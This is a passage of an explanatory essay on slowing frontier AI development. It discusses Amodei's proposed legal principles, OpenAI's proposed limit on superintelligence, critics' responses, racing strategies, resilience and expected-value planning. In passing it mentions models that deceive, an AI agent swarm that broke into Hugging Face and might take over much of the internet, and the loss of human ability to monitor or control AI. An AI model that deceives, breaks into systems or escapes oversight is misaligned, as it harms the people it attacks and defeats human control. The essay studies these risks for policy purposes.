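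Amodei supports slowing down now, though he thought it made little sense in 2023. He says models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to make advanced AI safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate, and he believes one or two extra years of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

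This is similar to Bostrom's argument that a pause is most useful when dangerous systems are close, and it has the same weakness: people might begin too late. In September, Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. Six months from then is March 2027, which leaves little time to negotiate with other companies, let alone other countries.

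In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law. The law would apply only to the companies building the most advanced AI, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. They would have to do the following:

- assess the risks whenever they start training a new model or using it internally, and not just before they release it
- submit models to testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with regulators able to block training, internal use or release
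- give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees
- wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors
- stop at certain levels of capability until safety has improved to match

The waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. Companies could still use the new model for safety work during that time. Because the wait doesn't get shorter as research speeds up, it limits how quickly AI can improve itself. If each new model must wait 90 days before it can help with the next one, there can be only about four rounds of improvement a year, or about six with a 60-day wait.

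Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though Amodei said the wait could get longer. Fourteen days would allow up to 26 rounds a year, so at present the wait is hardly a limit. A company could also avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counted as "much more capable".

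The fifth principle comes closest to preparing and then pausing on a warning, since a company would stop when its model reached a dangerous level without adequate safeguards. But Amodei doesn't specify which levels are dangerous. In the example, preparation works because everyone knows in advance which sign will trigger the pause. Without an agreed sign, a company under pressure could always decide that the results were not yet bad enough.

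### How people responded

A few hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI proposed limiting how much more intelligent than people superintelligence could become, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The company argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. The limit could rise as safety methods improved, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each level. The first level would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

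OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could therefore make a model much more capable with little change in its perplexity.

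The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei would give these powers to government, while OpenAI relies on companies agreeing among themselves. OpenAI did make the unusually strong statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. Without someone to check, outsiders cannot know whether the company would act on it.

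Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. The leading company has an interest in rules that keep everyone in their current positions. That conflict of interest is a reason to have someone else write the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down is wrong. Amodei's November essay partly answers the objection, because it asks for laws that would bind his own company.

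Elon Musk backed the September essay but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

Others want Amodei to go further. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), safety experts say his proposed law would not stop the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A permanent ban makes sense to someone who thinks people could never control such a system, or that its benefits could never justify the risk. Someone who thinks alignment is hard but solvable would want a way to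 end the ban.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts they would have much force. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without changing what it did. thezvi says Anthropic already has one safety document for California's regulators and another that it actually follows.

thezvi also asks Amodei to separate his reasons for opposing a pause. One is that authoritarian countries might build advanced AI first, which would not apply if they paused too. The others are AI's benefits and Amodei's belief that developers can build it safely. If he would oppose even a worldwide pause, he is relying on the last two, and he gives little evidence that superintelligence can be made safe. Amodei promises to stop if he ever comes to believe otherwise. thezvi sees no explanation of how he would find out in time.

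### Racing for a lead

Alberto reports that President Trump answered Amodei in September by saying "whoever wins AI wins". A government that holds this view may believe that alignment will be easy, that a rival's victory would be intolerable, or that nobody else will stop. Any of these beliefs could make racing seem sensible, but only the first, if true, would make it safe.

Barnett and Scher list five main conditions for a US National Project to win the race. The United States would have to keep a large lead, avoid sabotage or war, stop others from stealing the technology, control AI that was rapidly improving itself, and turn its technical lead into lasting control over other countries' AI. If each condition had an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones had been, the whole plan would have about a 33% chance of working. To expect success at least half the time, a government would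 need about 87% confidence in each.

Even success would concentrate power in one government. Still, some of the work would be useful under other plans. For example, better protection against theft would help enforce a halt, and ways of measuring a country's lead would help it decide how long it could pause without losing that lead.

According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei still wants to use chip controls to give democracies time to slow down, and would add measures against the theft or unauthorised copying of models. If these measures extended a six-month lead to 12 months, American companies could delay for six more months without falling behind. But the measures could also convince China that the United States wanted a permanent advantage, which would make a joint slowdown harder to arrange.

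Amodei also thinks a leading company can improve its rivals' behavior, which he calls a "race to the top". When new employees join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few people do this. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can use this method to some extent without being in the lead. thezvi therefore questions whether the extra influence is worth the extra speed, and Amodei gives no figures that would settle the question.

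### Resilience without a slowdown

People who doubt that anyone can slow AI could try to make the rest of the world harder to damage. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or putting much more money into technologies that protect people, such as secure software and faster vaccine production. This plan does not require rivals to cooperate, and it would still be useful if a pause failed.

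It depends on defence keeping up with attack. Barnett and Scher doubt that it can, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. Defence may keep up with some dangers but not others. For example, a company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, faster than anyone could vaccinate millions of people.

Even computer security is a very large job. During the delay to its next model, Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to UA.News. If those were 99% of the total, about 180 would remain, and an attacker might need only one. Hospitals and water companies have far fewer engineers to do this work.

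Resilience would help most against misuse and against AI systems that are only somewhat more capable than people. MIRI would expect a superintelligence to get around defences that people designed. Someone who relies on resilience alone therefore has to believe that AI will not become that capable soon, or that it will be reasonably well aligned when it does.

### Planning only for winnable worlds

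People who think that survival is unlikely sometimes advise planning only for worlds in which their efforts can succeed. In one respect this is simply good arithmetic. The value of a plan is the chance of each possible situation multiplied by how much the plan improves survival in it:

value of a plan = Σ P(situation) × gain in that situation

A situation in which every available plan leads to the same result, whether survival or extinction, doesn't affect which plan is best. Similarly, a patient choosing between two medicines can ignore the possibility of a disease that neither would affect.

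People go wrong when they decide which worlds are winnable by considering only the plan they already prefer. For example, a foundation might be able to fund either a research programme or work towards a treaty that slows AI down.

| Situation | Chance | Gain from research | Gain from the treaty work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 30% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Alignment needs a few more months of work | 20% | 30 points | 10 points |
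| Alignment needs many more years of work | 50% | 0 points | 15 points |
| Average | | 6 points | 9.5 points |

The foundation can safely ignore the first row. But if its staff are researchers, they may also dismiss the third row as hopeless because their research would fail there. They would then compare 30 points with 10 and choose the research, although the treaty work would do more good on average. Campaigners can make the opposite mistake if they assume that a treaty is possible and ignore research that would help without one.

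A plan can also depend on unlikely assumptions that are easy to forget once people start working on the details. *AI 2040* succeeds only if the United States and China sign an agreement, inspections work, the agreement lasts about ten years, and researchers solve alignment in that time. If the chances of these steps were 30%, 70%, 50% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, the plan would have about a 7% chance of succeeding.

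As Kokotajlo told Axios, it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen. If the scenario raised the chance of an agreement from 30% to 40%, the overall chance of success would rise from about 7% to nearly 10%, and little would be lost if governments ignored it. A company would take a much greater risk if it acted as though the agreement were coming and neglected the safeguards it would need without one.

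Greenblatt's approach helps to avoid this mistake by covering what people should do at each level of political will, not only the most hopeful one. It also shows which work would be useful at several levels. For example, inspections of foreign data centres matter mainly under Plan A, whereas a good test for hidden aims could help a treaty body, a government, a company or a ten-person team.

The mistake is most dangerous when a company rushes ahead on the grounds that everyone is doomed unless its alignment method works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the method works. If it does, the company raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points by racing to build superintelligence before a careless rival does. If it doesn't, racing lowers the chance by five points because it leaves everyone less time. A company that planned only for the first case would race and expect a gain of ten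 points, but across both cases racing would lower the chance of survival by two points on average.
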